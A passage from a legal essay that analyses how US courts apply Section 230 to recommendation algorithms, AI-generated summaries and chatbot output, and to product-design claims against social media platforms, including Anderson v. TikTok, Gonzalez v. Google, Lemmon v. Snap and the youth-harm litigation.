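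But the need to put posts in some order does not justify every way of ordering them. A court could shield newest-first lists and pages of search results and still allow suits over predictions of what will keep a particular person watching. Breckenridge and colleagues also rejected the newspaper comparison. They argued that an editor decides what the whole public will see on the front page, while Facebook decides what each user sees in private and picks the material most likely to affect that person.

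This is the best answer to the front-page analogy, but it would require a judge to learn how a feed works before deciding whether the way it orders content qualified for protection. The lawsuit would then continue well past the early stage at which Section 230 is supposed to end it, even if the platform eventually won.

### Suggesting a connection

In his partial dissent in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.*, Chief Judge Robert Katzmann (2019) asked readers to imagine that they are published authors and that an acquaintance calls them. The acquaintance has read everything they have written, has also studied another author's work, and wants to introduce the two authors. Few people would call the acquaintance a publisher of either author's books. The majority replied that a telephone caller could never claim Section 230's protection anyway, since he isn't an interactive computer service. That is correct,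 but it does not answer Katzmann's point that introducing people is a different activity from publishing what they wrote.

Katzmann's textual argument rested on the word "the". Section 230 forbids treating a platform as "the publisher" of information that someone else provided, so he asked whether a claim had to treat Facebook as the publisher of particular posts. He thought the claims over friend and group suggestions did not, because Facebook was telling users that they, specifically, would like certain people or groups, and was building networks that might not have existed otherwise. It could stop introducing terrorists to one another without changing or removing any posts.

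He gave the example of two researchers studying the Islamic State on Facebook. One befriended a single account that supported the group, and Facebook suggested dozens more. The other had only liked ordinary news pages about the Philippines and Marawi, a city there the group had seized. Facebook still suggested that this researcher befriend the group's supporters and fighters.

Katzmann's opinion was narrower than the general attack on protection for recommendation algorithms that readers often take it to be. In a footnote he wrote that the algorithm that fills the newsfeed would remain immune, and so, based on the plaintiffs' limited description, would the one that recommends videos. This is hard to explain if the problem is the message "you will like this", since a personalized feed implies the same thing about every post in it. His other point, about building networks, explains the distinction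 better. He also stressed that terrorism claims are unusual because they punish giving help. Defamation law punishes publication itself, so in his view better targeting would make no difference to a defamation claim.

Judge Rushing made a similar distinction in *M.P.*, for a simpler reason. She agreed that precedent protected Facebook's choice of posts for Roof's feed, but she would have let M.P. pursue a negligence claim over a feature headed "Groups You Should Join" because Facebook wrote those words. M.P. had alleged that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all extremist group joins. The Fourth Circuit majority answered that M.P. never alleged that Roof had seen those words or joined a specific group because of them, and it expressly declined to decide whether Section 230 covers such suggestions.

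Her approach is easy to apply, but it may also be easy to evade. A platform could delete the heading, show the same groups in the same place, and regain its protection.

### Justice Thomas and the Gonzalez case

Justice Clarence Thomas argued more broadly that lower courts had stretched the text of Section 230, beginning in *Zeran*. He made the argument in a statement in October 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute between two makers of security software. He urged the Court to examine Section 230 in a suitable case. Because the same 1996 law made it a crime to knowingly display certain material to children, even if someone else created it, he thought it odd to read Section 230 as abolishing all liability for distributors who knew what they were carrying.

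Thomas also objected to protecting everything that courts call an editorial function. Under those courts' rulings, he wrote, a site could solicit thousands of potentially defamatory statements, pick several, add commentary, feature the result prominently, and still keep its immunity. He doubted that such a site had played no part in developing the content.

His statement has no legal force, and its main proposal, restoring distributor liability, is not specific to recommendations. It would expose platforms to liability for hosting content as well as ranking it, and would bring back the pressure Wilkinson had described to delete material when someone complains about it.

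A case about recommendations soon reached the Court. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, was killed in the Islamic State's attacks in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to people likely to be drawn to them. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Section 230 barred most of the suit. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed only because *Dyroff* bound her, and wrote that she would otherwise not have treated recommending content as publishing.

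In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family argued before the Supreme Court that Section 230 protects platforms when they display a video but not when they recommend it. Their lawyer also argued that thumbnails, the small clickable pictures that lead to videos, are partly YouTube's own content because YouTube generates the web addresses behind them. Google replied that every display of content involves choices of this kind. It warned that if platforms could be sued over those choices, some would remove anything risky and others would stop moderating.

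The US government took a position between the two. It said Section 230 barred claims that YouTube should have removed the videos, but not claims over its recommendations, because those conveyed YouTube's own message. It added that the family would still have to prove that recommending videos counted as helping terrorists.

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, supported Google. They told the Court that modern recommendation systems descend from methods of curation that existed in 1996, and that Congress meant the law to cover later technology. Their account is useful evidence of what services did at the time, but weaker evidence of what the statute means, because Congress voted on the statute's words, not on an explanation two of its members gave 27 years later.

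The justices seemed reluctant to decide which recommendations Section 230 protects. Elena Kagan remarked that they were not the nine greatest experts on the internet and wondered whether the job belonged to Congress. Thomas himself asked how an algorithm that showed cooking videos to people who liked cooking could be helping terrorists when it worked the same way for other interests.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that allegations very similar to those in *Gonzalez v. Google* did not amount to aiding an attack. It decided *Gonzalez* the same day in a short unsigned opinion. Because the family's complaint appeared to state little if any plausible claim under terrorism law, the Court saw no need to rule on whether Section 230 would have blocked it, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

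### A middle position

The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a compromise in a brief it filed on July 31, 2026, in the Buffalo case. It warned that removing all recommendation algorithms from the shield would be devastating for free speech online. It would therefore protect a platform's use of them unless the algorithm contributes materially to the alleged illegality in some way "beyond the mere amplification of speech". Decisions that cannot be separated from publication would keep the shield, and harmful design or engineering decisions could lose it. (New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit that November because the shooting was not a foreseeable result of their design choices, as Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reported.)

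This returns to the part of *Roommates.com* about the search system. Suppose a landlord posts an ordinary advertisement for a flat, and a platform's software shows it only to men. The advertisement is lawful, and the discrimination comes entirely from the choice of audience. The platform has done more than amplify the advertisement, so it would lose Section 230's protection. If the software instead spread a defamatory post to a million people, the platform would keep that protection, because the post was already defamatory.

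The test works well in these cases because it is clear what makes each one illegal. It is harder to use in a negligence suit over lawful content. A plaintiff can argue that the platform was careless in showing the material to a particular person, in which case the platform supplied all of the alleged illegality. The platform can respond that it only amplified what someone else made. A judge has to settle that disagreement by interpreting the word "mere", which provides little guidance.

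### The example feed

Suppose the teenager in the example feed watches the stunt video, copies it and ends up in hospital, and the family sues the platform for negligently ranking the video first. Under *Force* and *M.P.*, the platform would probably win a motion to dismiss. It is an interactive computer service, and the claim treats it as a publisher because the family objects to its showing the teenager dangerous content. The performer made the video, and the platform ranked it with the same formula it used for every other post. A different weight would have put the friend's photo first, but these courts would regard the choice of weight as an editorial decision.

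The other readings differ on what the family is complaining about. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the platform also displayed the words "You should join" above a group for stunt fans.

| Reading | Keeping the video up | Ranking it first | Suggesting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Force* | Shielded | Shielded | Shielded |
| Majority in *M.P.* | Shielded | Shielded | Undecided |
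| Judge Rushing | Shielded | Shielded | Not shielded |
| Chief Judge Katzmann | Shielded | Shielded | Not shielded for terrorism claims, less clear for negligence |
| US government in *Gonzalez* | Shielded | Not shielded | Not shielded |
| Knight Institute | Shielded | Shielded if it only amplifies | Depends on what the suggestion adds |

Under Thomas's approach, the platform's liability would depend on what it knew. If hospitals had already warned it that viewers were copying the stunt, it might be liable as a distributor simply for keeping the video up. That would require state law to impose a duty on distributors of dangerous videos, as it does on distributors of defamatory books.

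Different facts could strengthen the family's case. If an employee had written "Try this at home" over the video, the platform would be the content provider for those words under any of these readings. If the platform had raised the scores of dangerous stunts for viewers under 18, the family could allege that it promoted the material because of its subject, an allegation missing in *Force*. The platform would still reply that publishers routinely choose subjects for their audiences.

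## The argument that a recommendation is the platform's own speech

Section 230 protects a platform only against claims over information that someone else provided. The majorities in *Force* and *M.P.* treated a recommended post as its author's information, however the platform had ranked it. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit held instead that TikTok is speaking for itself when it recommends a video, and that Section 230 does not cover a platform's own speech. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

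### Nylah Anderson's For You page

On December 7, 2021, Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, tried the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking until they pass out. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, found her and rushed her to hospital, where Nylah died five days later.

According to the complaint in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2022), Nylah saw the challenge on her For You page, a personalized stream of videos that starts when a user opens the app, so she did not have to search for it. The algorithm allegedly chose videos using her age and other demographic details, what she had watched and shared, and data from her device. TikTok had publicly described the system as one that delivers what is "likely to be of interest to that particular user". Her mother's lawyers used that description to argue that the algorithm had picked a choking video as suitable for a ten-year-old.

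They also alleged that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was sending it to children, and that several had already died. The judges had to assume this was true because TikTok moved to dismiss before either side had to prove anything. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, pointed out that the challenge is older than the internet. That has no bearing on Section 230, but it could matter to a jury deciding what caused her death.

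The suit claimed negligence and a defective product, and expressly denied treating TikTok as a publisher. Judge Paul Diamond dismissed the case under Section 230 in October 2022. He wrote that the wisdom of such immunity was "something properly taken up with Congress, not the courts" (Fortune, 2022).

### From curation to speech

The Third Circuit reversed most of that ruling in August 2024. Judge Patty Shwartz's opinion is short, and its central argument has three steps:

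1. Section 230 covers only information "provided by another", so a platform can be sued over its own expression.
2. Eight weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that a feed reflecting a platform's editorial judgments is the platform's own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects.
3. If curation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too".

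Nylah's mother was suing over the recommendation. Shwartz reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. She acknowledged in a footnote that the speech "captures certain third-party speech", but thought this made no difference because *Moody* treats selecting other people's words as a form of speech.

The ruling is narrower than this summary suggests. *Moody* had left open whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to how users behave online. Shwartz did not have to answer that, because TikTok conceded that the algorithm in the complaint was indistinguishable from the ones in *Moody*. She also relied on the fact that Nylah had not asked for the video. The decision did not settle whether TikTok could be sued for merely hosting the video, and Anderson's lawyers had accepted that Section 230 might well protect that.

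Shwartz recognized that she was departing from earlier law. She cited a 2003 decision of her own court, which had applied *Zeran*, and decisions from seven other federal appeals courts, including *Force* and *Dyroff*. She noted that all of them came before *Moody*. However, the Supreme Court never mentioned Section 230 in *Moody*.

### Judge Matey's telegraph operators

Judge Paul Matey agreed that most of the suit should go forward but did not rely on *Moody*. He began with telegraph companies, which were ordinarily not liable for carrying a message such as "John is a crook" because the operator had no means of knowing whether John was honest. A company could be liable if it knew the message was harmful. Matey argued that the judges in *CompuServe* and *Stratton Oakmont* relied on the same distinction when they separated publishers from distributors.

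Matey reasoned that because Congress wrote Section 230 within months of *Stratton Oakmont*, it used "publisher" in the sense courts had given the word in such cases. On that reading, a platform is not liable for merely hosting a video. It can be liable for continuing to distribute the video after learning that it kills children, and for recommending such a video to a child, which Matey called TikTok's own conduct. He would have dismissed only the claims about the videos' "mere existence" on the app.

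Matey's reading is close to Justice Thomas's and has the same weakness, because Matey did not say how it would avoid the pressure on platforms to delete whatever draws a complaint. He answered TikTok's argument based on the list of protected software in subsection (f)(4). He read the list to mean that organizing other people's posts does not by itself make a platform a content provider, and he concluded that the list gives no immunity of its own.

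The two opinions differ in what a family would have to show. Under Shwartz's, Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from a claim about its expressive recommendations, whatever the platform knew. Matey's reasoning depends on what the platform knew, and it also applies to hosting. He declined to use the terms "first-party" and "third-party" speech because he thought they confused the statute with the Constitution. He didn't direct that remark at anyone, but it describes his colleagues' reasoning in the same case.

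### Back in the trial court

TikTok asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, but the ruling stood. The suit returned to Philadelphia, but in June 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, sent it to California. The panel groups similar federal suits before one judge until trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was already handling a large group of suits there that accuse social media companies of addicting teenagers.

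Tawainna Anderson objected to the transfer, saying that her daughter had not been addicted to TikTok and that Judge Gonzalez Rogers in California had already used Section 230 to dismiss claims about how algorithms choose what to show. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation answered that Anderson's complaint was full of allegations about addictive design, that other families in the group had also lost children to the Blackout Challenge, and that Gonzalez Rogers could send the case back if it did not belong with the others.

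So the lawsuit that produced the best-known ruling against the shield is now in a region whose appeals court reads Section 230 the other way. An appeals court's decision ordinarily continues to govern the same case after it moves, which should protect the family's win, but that rule doesn't help the other families in the group. The win also only allowed the family's lawsuit to continue. The Third Circuit did not decide whether TikTok had been careless, whether its app was defective, or whether the recommendation caused Nylah's death.

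### Does expressive mean first-party?

The main objection is that the conclusion in Shwartz's third step does not follow. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, argues that a right to arrange other people's material does not turn any of it into the arranger's own speech for the purposes of a statute. For example, choosing and ordering the poems in an anthology is an expressive act, and copyright law gives the editor rights in the selection. But the editor did not write the poems, and anyone asked who "provided" the third one would name the poet.

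Every publisher makes expressive choices. A newspaper expresses a judgment when it prints one reader's letter and throws away another, and a platform does the same when it deletes pornography and leaves Dana's post about the baker up. If an expressive choice were enough to make the result first-party speech, Section 230 would protect hardly any publishing decisions, even though it specifically names publishers. The platform that moderated most carefully would be the most exposed to liability. Prodigy was in that position in 1995, and Congress wrote the section to end it. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns in its subtitle of "a New Moderator's Dilemma".

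*Anderson* could also discourage platforms from writing safety rules into their ranking algorithms. The Court in *Moody* did not decide whether algorithms that respond only to users' behavior are expressive, so a platform whose ranking included safety rules would look more expressive, and therefore less protected under *Anderson*, than one that ranked purely by what holds attention. A cautious company might conclude that it should remove its rule against dangerous stunts.

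Supporters of the result often answer by appealing to fairness. Shwartz quoted Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility once it could make them liable. This complaint has some force as a matter of policy, but it is a weak argument about the statute because Congress can add a statutory protection on top of a constitutional one. Two industry groups, SIIA and CCIA (2026), told New York's highest court in the Buffalo case that the two protections work together.

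A better reply is that readers sometimes object to an anthology's selection. If an editor puts a poem with bomb-making instructions in a book for young children, parents will blame the editor as well as the poet, because it was the editor who gave the poem to children. Anderson's lawyers made a similar argument. They said the For You page carries its own message, that these videos will interest this viewer, and that only TikTok supplied that message. The definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating information, so a video and its recommendation can be separate pieces of information with different providers.

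How far this argument helps Nylah's family depends on whether the harm came from the video or from the recommendation. The message "You will like this" is harmless above a cooking video. Nylah was hurt because she copied what another user had filmed, so a court that focuses on the video will say that the claim concerns third-party content. But a court could focus instead on the audience, because the same video is much less dangerous to a forty-year-old, and TikTok alone decided to show it to a ten-year-old. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second identifies something the platform added, which Shwartz's argument does not require. Her inference would remove Section 230 protection from a sensible recommendation as readily as from a reckless one, and leave state law to distinguish between them later.

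EPIC, a privacy organization that wants platforms held to account, similarly welcomed the outcome but regretted that the court had reached it through the First Amendment "instead of careful Section 230 reasoning".

### How other courts have received it

Few courts have followed *Anderson*. The Fourth Circuit decided *M.P.* six months later and sided with *Force*. In the Buffalo case, Lindley wrote for the majority in July 2025 that winning on the own-speech theory creates a difficulty, because the First Amendment may protect a recommendation that is the platform's own speech. The judges wrote that Section 230 and the First Amendment together gave platforms a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* had read *Anderson* to mean that a platform gains one protection as it loses the other, but the New York judges thought a platform could have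 both.

A federal trial court in California took the same position in *Bogard v. TikTok*, a suit over how YouTube and TikTok responded to reports of harmful videos. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in March 2025, and the judge dismissed it again. The judge found that, to the extent Section 230 protected the companies' conduct, the First Amendment also protected it "for the same reasons". In *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs’ Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties*, Goldman calls this a silent rejection of *Anderson*, and it is hard to read the ruling any other way.

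The most important response so far is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* on April 28, 2026. Two Rohingya women, members of a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, alleged that Facebook's ranking had encouraged the hatred behind the attacks on their villages. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated their theory with a hypothetical user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws furious comments, the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more stories like it instead of recipes.

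The Ninth Circuit ruled against the women. Nelson wrote for the court that, under the circuit's precedents, a platform acts as a publisher when it matches people with posts, including posts they never asked for. But all three judges on the panel said those precedents had gone too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, who had made the same complaint in *Gonzalez* five years earlier, wrote a concurrence that Judge William Fletcher joined. According to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, she would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and would leave out promoting content or connecting users. She asked the full court to reconsider, and cited the conflict with *Anderson* as one reason. Nelson wrote separately that his court had turned Section 230 into an all-purpose shield that the statute's original meaning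 does not support.

Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected that the appeals court could have left Section 230 alone, as the trial judge had by dismissing the suit as filed too late. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed the request.

For now, the old rule holds in the Ninth Circuit. On November 3, 2026, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a different panel rejected a trafficking victim's argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*. It held that she could not avoid Section 230 by basing her claim on Instagram's recommendations rather than on the users they connected. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it came six months after Berzon called for a change and gave no sign that the court was making one.

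A California case also puts pressure on *Anderson*. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law that restricts personalized feeds for children. He found that the platforms had not shown, at that early stage, that their feeds were expressive, because relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" was not an expressive judgment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) argued that the ruling was badly wrong. Whether or not the ruling survives, it removes the second step of Shwartz's argument for the feeds it covers. If a feed expresses nothing, it can't be the platform's speech, and a family suing the platform would need another way around Section 230. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, had expected features that lose Section 230's protection to gain constitutional protection, but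 it noted that Davila's order puts this in doubt.

### The stunt video, recommended or searched for

The family of the teenager in the example feed would much prefer to sue in Philadelphia. The platform put the stunt video first for someone who had not searched for anything. Under *Anderson*, the family could sue over that placement, but probably not over the platform's hosting the video.

Even there, the platform could argue that its algorithm responds only to how users act and therefore belongs to the category *Moody* left open, an argument TikTok gave up. All three numbers in the platform's formula are predictions of what the teenager will do, based on past behavior. The family would answer that someone gave completed views ten times the weight of likes, and that this is a judgment about what a feed should contain. Their argument would be stronger if the platform also considered age, as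 TikTok allegedly did, or if it had rules that kept other kinds of dangerous video out of recommendations.

If the teenager instead searches for "rooftop stunts" and finds the same video at the top of the results, the platform "may be viewed more like a repository" of other people's content, the Third Circuit said, without going further. The distinction makes some sense because the teenager has asked for this kind of video and knows what to expect, though someone who searches for "things to do when bored" has not really asked for a stunt. But the distinction does not follow from the court's own reasoning. The platform also selects and orders search results, often using the same predictions, so a results page is no less expressive than a feed. For Matey, the search would matter less, because a platform that knew children were copying the video and kept it up could be liable however they found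 it.

Real users also use both the feed and the search box. A teenager might see one stunt in the feed, search for more, and then find the feed full of them. In one case, a New York court held that it could not rule on Section 230 until the parties had exchanged evidence on how a boy named Zackery "was directed to the subway surfing content", meaning videos of people riding on the outside of trains. Goldman, in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Proceeds Against TikTok and Instagram*, asked what such evidence could change and objected that one of the section's purposes is to spare platforms this kind of inquiry. But if different rules apply to the feed and the search box, someone has to find out which one the user was using.

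### When the platform writes the words

Many platforms now generate text as well as arrange what others have written. X built its ranking model from Grok, which answers users' questions in the same app, so closely related software both scores posts and writes answers. The own-speech argument is much easier to make about the answers, because no one else chose the words, and it does not depend on *Moody*.

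Other cases fall between these two, and the older ones favored platforms. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a result in which his name followed the phrase "indecency with a child". Google's software had taken both from a list of Texas court decisions, where his unrelated case came right after a criminal one. Every word in the snippet came from the list, but the way Google combined them suggested a connection between O'Kroley and the crime. He sued for $19.2 trillion. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only edited someone else's text automatically.

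The court in *Roommates.com* had given an example that supports the opposite result. An editor who removes "not" from a user's message that someone "did not steal the artwork" creates the libel and loses immunity, even though the editor added nothing. The two cases are consistent if the test is whether the edit made the text unlawful, not merely whether it shortened it, but under that test O'Kroley's case looks closer than the Sixth Circuit thought. Automatic headlines raise the same problem more sharply. In December 2024 Apple's notification software condensed a set of BBC alerts into the statement that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself, which the BBC had not reported.

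Dana's post shows where the line probably falls for AI summaries. Suppose someone asks a search engine about Ruiz's bakery and its summary reads "One local resident says Ruiz knowingly sells contaminated bread". The search company chose the wording, but the accusation came from Dana, so under the material contribution test the company has a fair argument that it only passed the accusation on. Subsection (f)(4) supports that argument a little, since it lists software that can "digest" and "translate" content, and digesting a text requires changing its words. The argument is weaker if the summary drops "one local resident says" and states the accusation as fact. If Dana had written about a different baker and the software attached the story to Ruiz, no third party would have provided the false statement, and it is difficult to see what Section 230 would protect.

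Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar distinction during the argument in *Gonzalez*. He said that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, which is content "that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and he assumed that it is unprotected in order to ask a question about recommendations. His remark was not a ruling. Cox and Wyden said soon afterward that Section 230 does not cover what chatbots generate.

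A company could still defend a wholly generated answer by describing its language model as a neutral tool that recombines third-party content, since the model learns from text that other people wrote and responds to a prompt that the user wrote. But a content provider need only be responsible "in part" for creating content, and a model that composes a new sentence about a real person has at least a part in creating it. Critics of *Anderson* can accept this without contradicting themselves, because they argued that ranking doesn't change the words.

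Few courts have had to rule on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, partly because defendants have chosen other defenses. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the generated summary above search results. The summary said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms but not this one, and Wolf River said that customers canceled contracts because of the summary. The parties first disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case, which did not require a decision on Section 230, and by the end of 2025 no court had said whether the section covers an AI Overview. This would be a good case for deciding that question, because Google can point to real web pages behind the summary, while Wolf River can respond that none of those pages accused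 it of anything.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI did not raise Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued over ChatGPT output that gave a journalist a fabricated accusation that he had embezzled from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, the journalist soon confirmed that the story was false and never published it, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damage.

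Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, where users design characters and the company's model writes what they say. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants could have argued that the characters were partly third-party content because other users had created them, but their motions to dismiss relied on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her ruling.

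## Claims about product design instead of content

Platforms usually win under Section 230 when a plaintiff blames them for a post or for showing it to someone. Many plaintiffs now bring design claims instead, blaming a feature of the product, such as a feed that never ends, rather than any particular post. According to Meta's August 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, nearly every state has sued social media companies over such features since 2022, as have school districts, local governments and private plaintiffs. A 2021 decision about a camera filter strongly influenced these suits.

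### The speed filter

Snapchat's Speed Filter let users add their speed to a photo or video. The app also gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a post showing 100 miles per hour would earn one. On May 28, 2017, Landen Brown, who was 20, used the filter in a car that a 17-year-old friend was driving through Wisconsin. The car reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree, killing Brown, the driver and another 17-year-old, Hunter Morby.

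Brown's and Morby's parents sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew about the danger from news articles, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three other accidents. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving but had not disabled it at dangerous speeds. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

The Ninth Circuit reversed. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Wardlaw (2021) applied the three-part test from *Barnes* and found that the parents' claim did not treat Snap as a publisher. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, a duty that publishers generally do not have. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. The claim also did not depend on third-party content, because Snap had built the filter and the reward system.

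Snap objected that the claim still depended on users sending their speeds to one another. Wardlaw answered that almost everything an internet company is involved in depends on publishing, but that this does not make every lawsuit about publishing. But she added in a footnote that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other users' posts of friends speeding, even if those posts had encouraged them to do the same.

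Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, wrote that the decision might mean Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. He thought it more likely that Section 230 still applies when the alleged defect produces third-party content, which would cover most lawsuits.

### Two questions about the duty

The Ninth Circuit turned *Lemmon*'s reasoning into a more general test in *Calise v. Meta* (2024). Two Facebook users said that scam advertisements had cheated them and that Meta had done too little to stop the scammers. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that courts should take each claim separately and ask two questions:

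1. Does the duty come from the company's role as a publisher, or from somewhere else?
2. What would the duty require the company to do? If it would have to monitor third-party content or face liability, Section 230 bars the claim.

The users' negligence claim failed because it would have required Meta to police ads. Their contract claim survived because Meta had allegedly promised in its terms to act against harmful ads. Keeping that promise might also require Meta to check ads, but Meta would have taken on that duty voluntarily, as Yahoo allegedly did by making a promise to Cecilia Barnes.

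*Estate of Bride v. Yolo* followed two months later. Yolo, an app that let teenagers send anonymous messages through Snapchat, told users it would reveal the identity of anyone who harassed others. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old in Oregon, received abusive messages through the app and killed himself in 2020. The Ninth Circuit let his family sue over the broken promise, but held that Section 230 barred their claim that anonymous messaging was a dangerous design for teenagers.

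The second ruling shows that the two questions do not settle every case. Yolo could have ended anonymity without reading or changing any messages, much as Snap could have disabled its filter. The court still treated the claim as one about content because the bullying messages had caused the harm. In *Lemmon*, the danger came from the driving, and the boys would have faced it even if they had never posted the result. So a plaintiff generally needs a duty that does not come from publishing, a remedy that leaves users' posts alone, and an injury that does not come from what those posts say.

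### Judge Gonzalez Rogers's list

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to apply this law to dozens of features in the federal youth-harm cases. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), she rejected both the platforms' argument that Section 230 barred all the main claims and the plaintiffs' argument that it barred none. For each feature, she asked whether the platform could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published third-party content.

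The table combines that order with her October 2024 ruling on the states' claims against Meta. "Allowed" means only that Section 230 did not block the claim.

| Feature | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scroll and autoplay | Barred | Giving the feed a stopping point would change how much third-party content the platform shows |
| Notifications about users' posts | Barred | Timing them is a decision about when to publish |
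| Notifications about the platform's own content, such as awards | Outside Section 230, but barred by the First Amendment | The platform is speaking for itself, and the claim would limit when and how often it speaks |
| Weak age checks | Allowed | The platform can check ages without changing any post |
| Weak parental controls | Allowed | The platform can give parents better tools without changing any post |
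| No optional time limits | Allowed | The platform only has to offer a tool, and the user decides whether to stop |
| No default time limits | Barred | The platform itself would have to stop showing posts |
| Recommendation algorithm | Barred | Choosing what to show, and to whom, is publishing even when software does it |

She allowed the claims that look most like complaints about an ordinary product. For instance, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta blocks a child who enters a birth date showing an age under 13, but immediately lets the child try again with an earlier date. They also alleged that deleting a Facebook or Instagram account requires pressing about seven buttons and waiting 30 days. Meta could fix both problems without changing or removing anyone's posts.

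Her distinction between optional and default time limits is harder to defend. The same timer could enforce both, and users who can switch off a default limit are still in control. But the distinction follows from her test, because a default limit would withhold posts from users who never asked for a limit.

The barred features have not dropped out of the litigation altogether. Gonzalez Rogers let the plaintiffs argue that platforms failed to warn users of known risks, because a company can give a warning and keep the feature. A state may therefore be able to complain that Meta didn't warn families about endless scroll, but not that Meta built it. She later applied similar limits to the school districts' claims, and described Section 230 and the First Amendment in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* as "a fairly significant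 limitation" on their theories. (The Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 of the federal suits go ahead in August 2026 without ruling on Section 230, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reported.)

### Where Judge Kuhl differs

In October 2023, a month before Gonzalez Rogers ruled, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in similar cases that she oversees in the California state courts. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. She reasoned that a social media platform changes for every user, and said applying that law to one was like forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". But she let the plaintiffs sue for ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, over how the companies designed and ran their platforms.

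Kuhl let the negligence claim proceed as a whole, without separating the features, because it rested on "the design features of the platforms" and not "the specific content viewed by plaintiffs", as quoted in The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023). The claim covered endless scroll, autoplay, weak age checks, and algorithms that the companies had allegedly built to keep minors on the platforms for as long as possible.

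The two judges disagree about recommendations. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that the companies were publishing because their algorithm selects third-party content. Kuhl focused on the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies tuned the algorithm for compulsive use despite knowing that this could harm children. In her view, the duty to avoid that harm is the duty of care that everyone owes, and it does not come from publishing.

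Their disagreement is limited, because Kuhl did not allow every claim about an algorithm. The platforms later asked her to strike further allegations, including that they had recommended inappropriate content to minors. In *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), she identified some features that could not be a basis for liability because of Section 230. She also wrote in a ruling on expert witnesses that plaintiffs may not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist", as Mekelburg reported in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*.

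Suppose a girl watches extreme diet videos until three in the morning. Judges Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers would both reject a claim that the platform should have taken the videos down. If she claims instead that the algorithm kept her awake and would have done so with other videos too, Kuhl would probably let her sue and Gonzalez Rogers would not.

### Nevada and Massachusetts

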